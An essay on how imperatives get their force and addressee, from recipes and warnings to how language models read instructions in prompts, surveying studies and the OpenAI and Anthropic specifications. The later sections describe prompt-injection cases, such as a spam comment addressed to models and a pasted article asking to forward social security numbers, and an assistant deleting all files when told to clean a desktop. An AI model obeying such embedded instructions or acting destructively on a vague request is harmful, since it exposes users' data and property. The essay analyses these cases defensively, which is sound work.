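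The curious questioner is also a problem for the other theories. Kaufmann's theory requires the addressee to face a decision, and Condoravdi and Lauer's requires a goal for the speaker to adopt. Both could treat the question as introducing a supposition, so that the answer means "If you want to get to Union Square, take Broadway to 14th". As with the illegal taxis, the decision then arises only under the supposition. This would explain why "Sure, okay" is odd, since the questioner has nothing to agree to. It would also explain why directions resemble ordinary advice without treating them as assertions, which seems better than giving them a different force.

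### How recipes differ from conversation

A recipe writer doesn't know who will read the recipe, and nobody has asked a question. The title takes the place of a question by naming a dish that some readers may want to make. In a similar example from Roberts, "To prepare an artichoke, pull out the central leaves", the opening phrase states the goal, and nobody takes the sentence as a reason to buy artichokes.

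Manuals can combine several goals. Vander Linden and Di Eugenio, in *A Corpus Study of Negative Imperatives in Natural Language Instructions*, quote directions for cutting a shape out of the middle of a piece of wood. The reader should first drill a hole in the waste part, near a corner of the pattern if they want to keep the waste, and should avoid drilling through the pattern line. Drilling the hole and avoiding the line serve the goal of making the cut, while drilling near a corner serves a goal that only some readers have.

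If a recipe added its steps to every reader's to-do list, someone reading a cookbook in bed would have hundreds of new tasks. Portner could reply that readers accept the steps only when they decide to make the dish. That seems true of cooks, but the reader in bed also understands the recipe, and understanding it doesn't mean considering a proposal to start cooking.

In Roberts's theory, an imperative applies only where the action would serve the addressee's goals, so the recipe gives the reader in bed nothing to do. But then she trivially fulfils the instructions, like the soldier who no longer cares about the army. It would be more natural to say that she has neither followed the recipe nor failed to follow it, just as nobody wins or loses a bet on a cancelled race.

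The order of the steps matters too. A to-do list in Portner's sense is a set, so it has no order, and a plan in Roberts's theory likewise pairs a goal with a set of smaller goals. The content of each step therefore has to include its place in the order, so "Add the tomatoes" in a recipe means adding them after the previous step. Readers usually infer this from the order on the page, as they do with the events in a story.

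Recipes also leave out objects that people would mention in conversation. A cook might tell a helper "Bake it for 20 minutes", but the recipe has "Bake for 20 minutes". The missing subject of an imperative is nearly always the addressee, whereas the missing object can change from step to step. Often it is a mixture that no earlier phrase names, so the reader has to work out what the previous steps have produced. The omission is part of the style of written instructions and not of imperatives in general, since people at dinner don't ask for the salt by saying "Pass!" Product labels also leave out objects, as in "Shake well before use".

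### A recipe worked through

The following short recipe has all these features:

**Tomato sauce with garlic, for two**

1. Warm two tablespoons of olive oil in a pan.
2. Add two sliced cloves of garlic. Cook gently for one minute.
3. Add a tin of tomatoes. Simmer for 20 minutes.
4. Season and serve.

In step 2, the reader has to cook the garlic in the oil. The missing object is everything in the pan in step 3 and the finished sauce in step 4. The recipe's title determines what counts as a mistake.

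| What the reader does | How it counts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fries the garlic until it is black | Mistake | The sauce will taste bitter |
| Simmers the garlic alone for 20 minutes, then adds the tomatoes | Mistake | She has misunderstood the order and the missing object |
| Uses three cloves of garlic | Harmless variation | It is still tomato sauce with garlic |
| Adds the salt with the tomatoes | Harmless variation | The order of these two steps hardly affects the result |
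| Stops after step 2 because a friend invites her out | Giving up the goal | She no longer wants to make the sauce, so the other steps no longer apply |
| Reads the recipe in bed | Not taking part | She hasn't started to make the sauce |

Whether departing from a recipe is a mistake can depend on the reader's intentions. A reader who forgets the garlic has made a mistake, but one who leaves it out because she dislikes it has decided to make a different sauce and may be happy with it. Any harm from not following the recipe is her own, as Hobbes observed about counsel.

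The situation changes if a head chef tells a trainee to make the sauce exactly as written. Using three cloves is then disobedience, even if customers prefer the sauce that way. The recipe's wording is the same, but the trainee's reason to follow it is now that the chef wants it followed.

A recipe can also be wrong. If it gives a simmering time of 20 minutes for a sauce that needs 40, a reader who follows it can fairly complain that the recipe was mistaken. This supports Charlow's view that instructions are informative and matches Hobbes's description of counsel as speech that passes on experience of the consequences of actions. But the complaint could equally be about an implied claim that these steps produce a good sauce, so it doesn't show that each imperative is an assertion.

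### Warnings in instructions

Writers of instructions also have to warn readers against actions that would spoil the result or hurt them. Vander Linden and Di Eugenio studied how writers do this in about four megabytes of written English instructions, made up of recipes, two complete do-it-yourself manuals, instructions for computer games and software, and administrative forms. They searched for wordings such as "don't" and "take care", took a sample and removed the examples that were not negative imperatives. This left 239, of which 167 began with "don't" or "do not" and 72 used a phrase like "be careful not to".

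They each independently judged whether the writer of a warning would expect the reader to do the unwanted thing deliberately, and whether the reader would already know that the result was bad. They did not classify the warnings by the kind of danger. They agreed on 76.1% of the examples for the first question (κ = 0.51, moderate agreement after correction for chance) and 92.5% for the second (κ = 0.75, substantial agreement). They then analysed the 165 examples on which they agreed about both.

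| Form | Examples | Reader might do it deliberately | Reader already knows the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't", "do not" | 106 | 61 | 3 |
| "Be careful not to", "take care not to" and similar | 59 | 0 | 32 |

Both differences between the forms were statistically significant (p = 0.001). "Do not scrub or wet-mop the parquet" is typical of the first form, because readers might choose to scrub the floor without knowing that this damages it. "Be careful not to burn the garlic" is typical of the second, because no cook burns garlic on purpose and every cook knows that burning it is bad.

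The pattern is clear, but it may be somewhat weaker in the full sample, because the analysis left out the 74 examples on which the two judges disagreed. The judges were also testing a hypothesis that one of them had proposed earlier, and they presumably saw the wording of each warning when judging it. A stricter test would use judges who saw only a description of the action.

The results fit the idea that practical imperatives address a decision. "Do not scrub the parquet" rules out an option that the reader might choose. No one would choose to burn the garlic, so the writer tells the cook to be careful, which she can choose to do. The fit is only partial, since writers also used "don't" for 45 things that readers would not do deliberately. One of these warnings was against charging a tool in very cold or very hot places. Readers do charge tools on purpose, but they may not think about the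 temperature.

Some warnings serve goals unrelated to the task, such as protecting the reader's health. One of the manuals tells readers not to sand old vinyl flooring that may contain asbestos, because sanding puts dangerous fibres into the air. Writers and readers can rely on such goals even when the text doesn't mention them. If a cook finds that her tin of tomatoes has gone off, she will throw it away even though step 3 tells her to add it, and nobody would say she had failed to follow the recipe.

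## How language models respond to imperatives in prompts

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text it receives, called the *prompt*. Suppose someone writes "Translate this into French" and gives the model a recipe that includes the sentence "Double the quantities to serve four." Both sentences are imperatives, but only the first tells the model what to do. The second is meant for the cook, so the model should translate it without changing the quantities.

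### Wrong force and wrong addressee

A model that doubled the quantities would be obeying an imperative addressed to someone else, which is an error of *wrong addressee*. In an error of *wrong force*, the user does address the model, but the model mistakes one speech act for another. For example, if a user writes "Put the prices in a table, if you like" and the model uses a table even though a list would clearly be easier to read, it may have treated permission as an order.

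Researchers can test whether a model mistakes an imperative addressed to someone else for an instruction to itself by putting one into a text that the model has to translate or edit. It is harder to detect when a model mistakes advice for an order, because following good advice looks the same as obeying an order unless there is a good reason not to follow the advice.

A model can also make the opposite of each error, by giving an order too little weight or by treating the user's own words as part of a text it has to process.

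### What people write in prompts

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Nearly all the prompts asked for information or for work on a task (97.7% in 2023 and 98.4% in 2025). The biggest change was that the share of prompts stating the action the user wanted fell by 14.9 percentage points. Some users pasted in text, such as song lyrics, with no instruction, which means the model has to infer what to do from text that wasn't addressed to it.

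These figures don't show how often users advise a model or give it permission. Šekrst and Karlić count commands, requests and advice as directives, as Searle does, and then divide directives by their wording. They class "Translate the song" as an imperative but "translate song" as an incomplete sentence, although the second is arguably also an imperative, shortened as in a recipe.

Earlier researchers tested which grammatical form gets the best answers. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) gave five models the same tasks as questions, orders and statements. One order was "Tell me if you find this movie review positive", and the matching statement was "You find this movie review positive." Questions and orders generally led to more accurate answers than statements, but neither was consistently better than the other. Accuracy on these tasks provides little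 evidence of how models interpret the force of an imperative, since a model can classify a review correctly without distinguishing an order from a suggestion.

### Commands rewritten as statements

Developers usually give a model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) studied the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and used a Google model to translate them into Mandarin, French and Spanish. Mason then wrote 22 short tests, one for each block that the assistant could do without, and ran each test three times on four models. The user's messages were always in English.

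One block restricts which tools the assistant may use while saving changes to a program. How well the models followed it depended heavily on the language it was written in, with an average variance of 0.157 between languages. Mason rewrote the block as a list of facts, with some tools listed under "Disabled" and some steps under "Required". The variance fell by 81%, to 0.029. With the Mandarin version, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from always failing the test to always passing it.

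To test whether the fall could be chance, Mason compared it with the changes in the other 21 probes, whose blocks stayed the same. None changed as much, which gives p = 0.045, or 1 in 22. This is the lowest p-value possible with 21 comparisons, and one larger change among them would have raised it above 0.05.

The effect came mostly from Claude Haiku. Mason reports that Gemini Flash 2.0 scored zero in every language with every version of the block, so its variance was zero. Low variance therefore doesn't always mean a model follows the instruction. But elsewhere Mason reports a perfect score for Gemini on the same probe in Mandarin, which contradicts the zero scores.

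Mason also removed blocks one at a time and measured how well Claude Haiku followed the instructions overall. Removing any block lowered the score in English, but removing most of them raised it in Spanish, as if the instructions were interfering with each other. For example, removing the instruction not to estimate how long tasks will take changed the score by −0.140 in English and +0.078 in Spanish. Mason also removed blocks in pairs. The average change in Spanish was +0.010 with the original blocks and −0.055 after Mason rewrote three of them as statements.

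Mason concludes that imperatives carry different social force in different languages, and that models have learned these differences from their training text. If so, a model could give an order more or less weight than the developer intended, depending on the language. But the study compares imperatives with statements, not orders with advice. Mason intended each rewritten block to keep the same content, whether that was a rule or only a preference.

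The comparison also involves more than grammar. Mason treats one Spanish block as imperative although it begins with "Debes usar" ("You must use"), a declarative with a modal verb. When sorting the blocks by style, Mason also counts "Do X" as declarative and contrasts it with conditional directions like "When X, do Y". The rewritten tools block replaced conditional directions with a short list, which may have been easier to translate or follow for reasons unrelated to force.

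The study has other limits:

- Three trials per probe is very few, especially as Mason used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time.
- No native speaker checked the machine translations.
- On some probes, the model judged its own output. The methods and the list of limitations put the number at 7 of the 22 probes, but a note on costs puts it at 18.
- All the results come from one system prompt, and Mason did not test whether the difference between English and Spanish could be chance.

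The study gives good reason to test instructions in more than one language, but it is weak evidence about how models process imperatives.

### When two instructions conflict

Researchers can also study the weight of an instruction by giving a model two that it can't fully follow at once. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 such pairs for *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*. In one, the model has to summarise the benefits of renewable energy using only bullet points, and also in a single paragraph without bullet points. They put both instructions in one message, with a short phrase before the second. They tried 400 phrases of 13 kinds, including claims of authority, appeals to urgency and reminders of past kindness.

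Without an added phrase, the five models tried to do both tasks 75% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. With a phrase, they followed only the second instruction in 27% to 64% of cases. Meaningless filler in the same place also changed the answers, but meaningful phrases made the models favour the second instruction 43% to 233% more often than filler did. The kinds of phrase ranked similarly in strength across the models (Kendall's W = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ten most effective phrases succeeded 74% to 85% of the time, and the ten least effective succeeded less than 11% of the time.

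Some of these shifts are reasonable. "Make this the sole focus right now" is an instruction to drop the other task, so a model that drops it has interpreted the user correctly. Claims of authority are more worrying, because nothing else in the prompt supports them. But reminders of past kindness, such as "I've been patient and understanding with you", were also among the strongest phrases, although between people they would support a request better than an order. So the models were not simply ranking instructions by the speaker's authority.

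Hypothetical phrases were among the weakest. One of them, "In a theoretical framework, how would you approach", turns the instruction into a question about method, so a model that doesn't prioritise the instruction may have correctly recognised its weaker force. Geng and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this. Both instructions come from the user and are for the model, and the study measures only which one the model prioritises, not whether it mistakes an instruction's force or addressee.

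*Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports a similar effect for two conflicting instructions with equal authority. Different ways of framing the conflict shifted the pattern of responses by 0.283 on average, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap), compared with 0.032 for ordinary rewording. This result also concerns priority, since neither instruction is merely advice.

### Mistaking advice for an obligation

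The closest test of whether models give a sentence the wrong force uses modal verbs instead of imperatives. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, point out that "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is reasonable advice but doesn't express an obligation. They took everyday sentences that express no obligation, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked models to classify them. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences without a modal verb as obligations, and 98% of those with one. For the smallest Llama model they tested, the share rose from 0% to 54%.

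People and GPT-4o also rated sentences, some from a collection about moral duties, on a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation).

| Sentences | Rated by | Average without a modal verb | Average with a modal verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | People | 1.90 | 3.33 |
| Everyday | GPT-4o | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| About duties | People | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| About duties | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 4.95 |

People also gave higher ratings to sentences with a modal verb, but the difference in GPT-4o's ratings covered almost the whole scale. GPT-4o also missed most of the duties that people recognised in sentences without a modal verb. In both cases, its ratings seem to have depended on the verb rather than on whether the situation involved an obligation.

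Park and colleagues' basic question was whether a sentence is "deontic", a technical term that arguably covers advice with "should" as well as duties. But they found the same bias when they asked whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, so the term doesn't fully explain the result. They reduced the bias by giving models worked examples with reasoning.

This result may not apply to imperatives in prompts. "Take an umbrella" has no explicit modal verb for a model to rely on. The study also measures what models say about a sentence, not how they respond when a user says it to them. A model could say that the sentence expresses an obligation and still leave the umbrella off a packing list.

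According to *The Deontic Gap* (2026), models also differ from people in the modal verbs they use in their own writing, using "should" and "have to" less and favouring "need to" and "must".

Other researchers have tested whether models recognise the purpose of an utterance. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), which includes indirect requests for guidance or action, finds that larger models interpret indirect utterances more like people do. But recognising an indirect request is a different task from recognising that an imperative is advice rather than an order. *DRInQ* (2026), which tests what questions convey in different contexts, groups ordering and advising together, so a model could confuse the two and still choose the right category.

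*XYEval* (2026) comes closer to everyday use. It tests coding agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out programming tasks. A simulated user confidently proposes a remedy for a problem and gives up the idea only if the agent fully explains why it won't help. In one version, the agent's instructions tell it to follow every suggestion exactly, so an agent that does so is not mistaking advice for a command. The simulated user also presents the remedy as an additional request, so an agent that goes along with it may be complying with the request or may believe the bad advice.

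### Imperatives in text to be processed

Researchers have tested much more directly whether models mistake an imperative in a text for one addressed to them. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, gave six models 2,000 texts to translate, proofread, rewrite or put into a different style. Each text contained its own task. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to proofread a sentence that began "Write a JavaScript function" but wrote the function instead.

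| Task contained in the text | Average share of cases handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Mathematical problem | 73.8% |
| Request for computer code | 61.2% |
| Reasoning question | 49.3% |
| Question that tests for social bias | 20.8% |
| Question about a long passage | 5.1% |

The requests for code were typically imperatives, while most of the other texts ended in a question. The models did better with the requests for code than with three of the four other kinds of text, so questions seem to be at least as distracting as imperatives. Length probably mattered too. When Hwang and colleagues varied the length of the passages, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 31% on the shortest to 2% on the longest.

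Telling the largest Llama model to treat any instruction or question in the text as plain text raised its accuracy in translating mathematical problems from 92% to 96%, but its accuracy on requests for code stayed at 82%. That fell to 8% when the instruction to translate came after the text. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested less obvious distractions. Each text contained three harmless leftovers, such as "(revise this paragraph)", a note from one editor to another. A model passed only if it did the user's task correctly and acted on none of them. Within the Qwen3 family, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest. The leading commercial models generally did better, but none was fully reliable.

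In the study, step-by-step reasoning made small and medium Qwen3 models worse but helped the larger ones. The larger models also have a different internal design, so the difference could come from size, design, or both.

Su and colleagues suggest that larger models over-interpret the text and treat passing remarks as instructions. As evidence, they measured how surprising a correct response and a distracted one were to each model. The distracted responses were 2.24 times as surprising as the correct ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times for a model with 32 billion parameters. However, the largest Qwen3 model wrote all the distracted responses. Its style may be less surprising to models closer to it in size, regardless of how they interpret the remarks.

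Training can reduce the error. After Su and colleagues trained a medium-sized Qwen3 model on 2,000 examples, its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the task and the text came in the same message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. The model followed ordinary instructions as well as before.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the user's words as part of the text. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, asked 20 models to edit 300 pasted texts, each followed by a casual comment from the user. One model, revising a technical question, worked the comment "I barely slept last night" into it as "After a sleepless night". Every model included some comments in the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. The table shows the results for three of the most capable models.

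| How the comment follows the text | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the next line | 19.0% | 32.0% | 29.3% |
| After a blank line | 21.0% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Outside markers around the text | 2.0% | 11.7% | 3.0% |
| Outside markers, with an instruction to leave it out | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A blank line after pasted text didn't significantly help any of the 20 models, although it shows a human reader where the text ends. Explicit markers helped 19 of them. One version of Claude Code now marks longer pasted passages automatically, but Panthi and colleagues calculate that a third of their texts would be too short to be marked.

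The comments in this study didn't ask for anything, so the results don't show whether models also lose instructions this way. A user who pastes in a letter and types "Keep it friendly" underneath relies on the same boundary between the pasted text and their own words. It would be easy to repeat the study with such imperatives and count how often they end up in the letter.

### An experiment to isolate force

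None of these studies compares an order with advice or permission while keeping the imperative the same. An experiment could do so by asking a model to write a web page for a hotel. The user says "Put the prices in a table", but each price comes with a long paragraph of conditions, so a list would be much easier to read. Only the context of the imperative changes:

| Use | Context | Suitable response |
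|---|---|---|
| Order | "I've decided on the layout and don't want it changed." | Use a table, and perhaps mention the problem |
| Advice | "I just want it to be easy to read. Here's a tip." | Use a list |
| Permission | The model has asked whether it may use a table, and the user says "Sure" | Use a list |
| Indifference | The user adds "Put them in a list. I don't care." | Use a list |

A program could count the tables, so no model would have to judge the answers. The simplest measure of whether a model distinguishes orders from advice is:

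D = P(table | order) − P(table | advice)

Each P is the share of answers with a table in that context. If a model uses a table in 95% of its answers after the order and 90% after the advice, D is 0.05, and the model treats advice almost like an order. If the share after the advice is 20%, D is 0.75. Researchers should report both shares as well as D, because a model that ignores every instruction also has a D near zero.

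The contexts could affect the layout by themselves. For example, "I just want it to be easy to read" might lead a model to choose a list even without the tip. Each context therefore needs a version without the imperative, to measure how much the imperative adds. The experiment also needs cases where a table is the better choice, to check that the model can recognise good advice.

In separate runs, the researchers could ask the model whether the user would mind a list. A model that answers "no" after the advice but still uses a table has identified the imperative as advice without acting on that distinction. The researchers should also give people the same tasks, because some people may treat a client's tip as an order too.

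Researchers could use the same sentence to test whether a model follows instructions addressed to someone else. They could include it in an old email to a web designer, ask the model to translate the email, and check whether the model puts the prices in a table, as the designer was told to do.

*Position* (2026), which argues that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, discusses choices such as "take an apple or an orange". It distinguishes speakers who don't care which option is chosen from those who have unstated preferences and trust the listener to act on them. In the hotel example, the user could mention early in the conversation that her guests read the page on their phones, where wide tables are hard to use. If she later leaves the layout to the model, a good assistant should still choose one that works on phones.

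## How an AI system should decide which imperatives bind it

A model that mistakes a tip about layout for an order may produce an awkward web page. The same mistake matters more if the model can spend the user's money or delete her files. An imperative *binds* an assistant if leaving it unfulfilled would count as disobeying someone. Suppose a user sends this message to an assistant that can search the web, make bookings and order groceries:

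> Book me a return trip from London to Edinburgh for the first weekend in May, with somewhere to stay. Don't spend more than £400. Take the train if you want. Have fun with it! My aunt wrote to me: "Fly, and stay in a hotel by the castle." I'm making this for friends on the Saturday, so I'll need a kitchen. *Mussel soup for six. Order three kilos of mussels the day before. Soften two onions in butter. Add the mussels and a glass of white wine.*

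The message contains nine imperative verbs, from "book" to "add". The assistant could obey every imperative from the user herself, infer from context which ones are orders, or rely on her to mark the orders.

### Obeying every imperative from an authorised person

The best case for obeying every imperative from an authorised person is that it makes the assistant predictable. The user knows what it will do, and anyone can check afterwards whether it did. The assistant also doesn't have to guess what a stranger really wants. As OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out, an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation.

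The main problem with treating every imperative as a command is that the assistant loses choices the user meant to leave open. It would have to book a train even if a flight were cheaper and quicker. "Have fun with it!" would become an order with no clear way to carry it out. If the user wrote "Take the train! Fly! I don't care", the assistant would have two conflicting orders.

A defender can reply that treating a permission as an order seldom does much harm, because people normally permit only what they can accept. The user may have preferred to fly, but she did say that the train was all right. This reply works for trains and tables, but not for permission to do something drastic. If she writes "Use my savings if you need to", she permits the assistant to spend them in an emergency. An assistant that treated this as an order would spend them even if there was no need.

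### Inferring the force from context

People infer a sentence's force from context, and an assistant can't entirely avoid doing the same. Some users give no instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out rules for how the company's models should behave, gives the example of someone who pastes in an error message and hopes for an explanation. Context can also help prevent an assistant from misreading a request, as in another of OpenAI's examples, where a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

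The main drawback is that inference is unreliable, as GPT-4o's errors with modal verbs illustrate, and hard to predict. The same imperative might bind an assistant in one conversation but not in another, and the user might not be able to tell why. OpenAI argues that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models become more capable, act more independently and reach more people.

The usual reply is that the assistant can limit the damage from a wrong guess by stating its assumptions, choosing steps that are easy to undo, and asking before doing anything with serious consequences. These precautions make mistakes less harmful, but they don't make the assistant predictable, so a developer who needs the same result every time would still have reason to prefer a fixed rule.

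### Asking writers to mark the force

Internet standards have a similar problem, because programs from different companies have to work together even if their programmers have only the written standard to go by. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines a small set of key words, often written in capitals, for RFCs, the documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force.

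| Key word | Meaning | Possible use in the travel message |
|---|---|---|
| MUST (also REQUIRED, SHALL) | An absolute requirement | "The total MUST NOT exceed £400" |
| SHOULD (also RECOMMENDED) | There may be good reasons to do otherwise, but only after weighing the consequences | "The journey SHOULD take less than six hours" |
| MAY (also OPTIONAL) | Truly optional | "You MAY book a train" |

Bradner calls words such as MUST and SHOULD "imperatives", though they are modal verbs and adjectives, not imperative sentences. They let the writer, who knows what she means, state how binding an instruction is. SHOULD also provides a category between required and optional, which a plain imperative lacks. If a user writes that a journey SHOULD take less than seven hours, an assistant that finds only a seven-hour journey within the budget may book it, but it needs a reason for doing so.

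Even MAY can impose a duty on someone. Under Bradner's definition, a program that leaves out an optional feature must still be able to work with one that includes it. Similarly, if the assistant may choose between a train and a flight, the user has to be ready to leave from either the station or the airport.

The main problem with marking is that people don't do it consistently. Bradner writes that the key words "must be used with care and sparingly", and in the next sentence that they "MUST only be used" to make systems work together or to limit harmful behaviour. Readers have to guess whether the lower-case "must" is any weaker. Someone typing a message on a phone is unlikely to mark commands more consistently than Bradner did. Writers may also mark everything as a MUST to get attention. Bradner tries to prevent one kind of overuse by telling writers not to impose a particular method where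 compatibility doesn't require it.

Software can do some of the marking instead. OpenAI recommends recording what an assistant may do in a semi-structured form, with separate fields for the tools it may use, the latest time it may act and the most it may spend. In one example, a user asks for flights, a hotel and ground transport for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists what it plans to reserve, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks whether this is right. The user can then just check the limits without having to learn a vocabulary for them.

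But marking a sentence's force doesn't show who should act on it. If the aunt had written "You MUST fly", she would still have been advising the user, not instructing the assistant.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 27, 2025 combines parts of all three policies. An instruction's authority depends on its source. Nobody can override root rules, which come only from the *Model Spec*. Below them come system instructions from OpenAI, then instructions from developers and users, and then guidelines, which context can override even without an explicit instruction. Quoted text, tool outputs and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default.

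OpenAI has updated the *Model Spec* twice since then, on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concern teenage users, false premises, and being clear about what a model can do. The notes list no changes to the rules about authority, though both updates also included small edits.

To find the instructions that apply, OpenAI has the assistant take these steps:

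1. Collect the instructions in the *Model Spec* and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages.
2. Give each instruction the authority of its source.
3. Set aside any instruction that conflicts with the wording or the implied intent of a higher one, that a later message from the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake.
4. Follow the rest.

None of these steps distinguishes orders from permissions or advice. OpenAI leaves that to a broader rule that the assistant should consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its literal wording. So an assistant that counts "Take the train if you want" as an instruction still has to work out that taking the train is optional.

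OpenAI also limits how far an assistant may infer what people want. If a user describes a dispute with a peer, the assistant can suggest how to approach the peer, but it must not contact the peer on its own initiative. It may use the user's long-term goals to interpret instructions, but it may pursue only goals that the instructions state or logically require.

How explicit a user has to be depends on what she wants to change. A model can infer permission to change its style, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing. But OpenAI lets users override the more important defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction, so that a model doesn't drift away from them unnoticed.

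When the assistant can act in the world, OpenAI wants it to be more cautious about unclear instructions. In one example, a user asks it to clean up her email by unsubscribing from newsletters she doesn't read and deleting old promotional messages. OpenAI suggests that the assistant first show her the list of newsletters and offer to archive the messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI also warns against asking users to confirm trivial steps, because they may get into the habit of approving everything.

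Instructions inside quoted text are information, not commands, unless someone with authority says otherwise. For example, a developer asks a model whether a comment on a website is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a message to language models saying that the comment isn't spam. The model should ignore this message and answer "yes".

In another example, an online shop gives its assistant a customer's quoted preferences but tells it to use them only for style. The customer tells the assistant to end every reply with a thank-you for shopping there and to grant any shipping discount he requests. The assistant should add the thank-you and refuse the discount. Both imperatives are in the same quotation, but the shop has authorized only the first.

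Users can also give authority to a text without saying so. A programmer who asks for a new feature normally expects the assistant to follow the instruction files in the project. When an instruction appears in the results of using a tool, OpenAI has the assistant weigh relevance and risk:

- It ignores instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task.
- It follows those that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk.
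- It asks about those that the user may intend but that could cause serious side effects.
- Otherwise, it makes its best guess and clearly tells the user about it.

Pasted text without quotation marks is harder, because the assistant has to infer where it begins and ends. OpenAI imagines a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to email to her team. The article ends with a request to search her email for "SSN", the abbreviation for a US social security number, and forward any matches to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary and ask whether she meant the last part. But the experiments with pasted texts show that models often misjudge where the pasted text begins and ends, even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

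These rules describe what OpenAI is aiming for. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec* and that it usually writes the rules for the present or up to three months ahead.

Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), on January 21, 2026. It describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models and plays a direct part in training them. The document names three kinds of "principals" for Claude to help: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Knowing who the principals are helps Claude decide whose imperatives can bind it, but a principal can also use an imperative to give advice or permission.

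Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines, for example on connecting it to other tools. Anthropic wants Claude to put these ahead of more general helpfulness because they often contain knowledge that Claude would otherwise lack. But it also wants Claude to recognise the deeper intention behind them, which is for Claude to behave safely and ethically. A guideline should therefore never conflict with the constitution as a whole, and Claude has a reason not to read one so literally that it defeats that intention.

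### The travel message, sentence by sentence

The most helpful rules for the travel message are to check who is speaking to whom before considering an imperative's force, and to treat quoted text as information.

| Part of the message | Addressee | Whose goal it serves | What would count as disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Book me a return trip …" | The assistant | The user's | Booking another weekend, or dropping the task without telling her |
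| "Don't spend more than £400" | The assistant | The user's | Going over £400 without her approval, even for a better trip |
| "Take the train if you want" | The assistant | The user's | Nothing, since the assistant may book a train or a flight |
| "Have fun with it!" | The assistant | Mainly the user's, if she hopes for an imaginative plan | Nothing |
| "Fly, and stay in a hotel by the castle" | The user | The user's, as her aunt sees it | Nothing, since the user herself may ignore it |
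| "Order three kilos of mussels …" | Whoever cooks the soup | The cook's | Nothing, unless the user asks the assistant to do the shopping |

The first two orders may conflict. If the cheapest suitable trip costs £450, the assistant can't both book it and respect the limit. It should tell the user before booking anything and ask whether she wants to spend more or change her plans. The delay may be inconvenient, but if the assistant books the trip anyway, it might not be able to get her money back.

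The assistant has no travel plans of its own, so the sensible interpretation of "if you want" is that the user is letting it choose what suits her. This permission doesn't let it exceed the limit, so if a train would bring the total to £430 and a flight to £380, the assistant should book the flight.

"Have fun with it!" is closer to a good wish than to an order, and the user may not mean much by it. At most, it invites the assistant to suggest something less obvious, such as a room in an old lighthouse, but it doesn't authorise the assistant to book a ghost tour at the user's expense.

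The aunt's advice doesn't bind the assistant, but it may still be useful, since the user presumably included it for a reason. The assistant could look near the castle first. However, the user also says that she'll need a kitchen, which most hotel rooms don't have. Although that sentence is a declarative, it states a requirement for the booking, so it should outweigh the aunt's advice. If the user had written "Do what my aunt says about where to stay", the advice about the hotel would have become an instruction. The assistant would then have needed to point out the problem with the kitchen, but it could still have chosen the train.

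The first line of the recipe is the easiest to mistake for an instruction to the assistant, because the assistant can order groceries. If it ordered the mussels without asking, the user might end up with six kilos. It could offer to order them instead. If she had asked it to buy everything for the soup, it should buy the amount in the recipe, because she would be asking it to follow the recipe when shopping.

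### A decision rule for doubtful cases

Some imperatives are ambiguous even when it is clear who is speaking to whom. Suppose the user had written only "Take the train", after mentioning that she doesn't mind long journeys, and the assistant had found a flight that otherwise looked better. Her sentence could be an order or a permission.

A simple way to decide is to compare the average costs of the possible mistakes. The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let *p* be the probability that the imperative is an order. Ignoring an order costs 50, and over-obeying a permission costs 20, because the user misses the better flight. The average costs are then:

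treating it as optional: 50 × p

treating it as binding: 20 × (1 − p)

| Probability of an order | Average cost if optional | Average cost if binding | Asking is best if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 8 | 8 |

At a probability of 0.2, the assistant should book the flight unless asking costs less than 10. At 0.6, it should book the train unless asking costs less than 8. When *p* is 2/7, or about 0.29, the two average costs are equal at about 14.3. With these numbers, a question that costs more than that is never worth asking. A question that costs 5 is worth asking whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.75.

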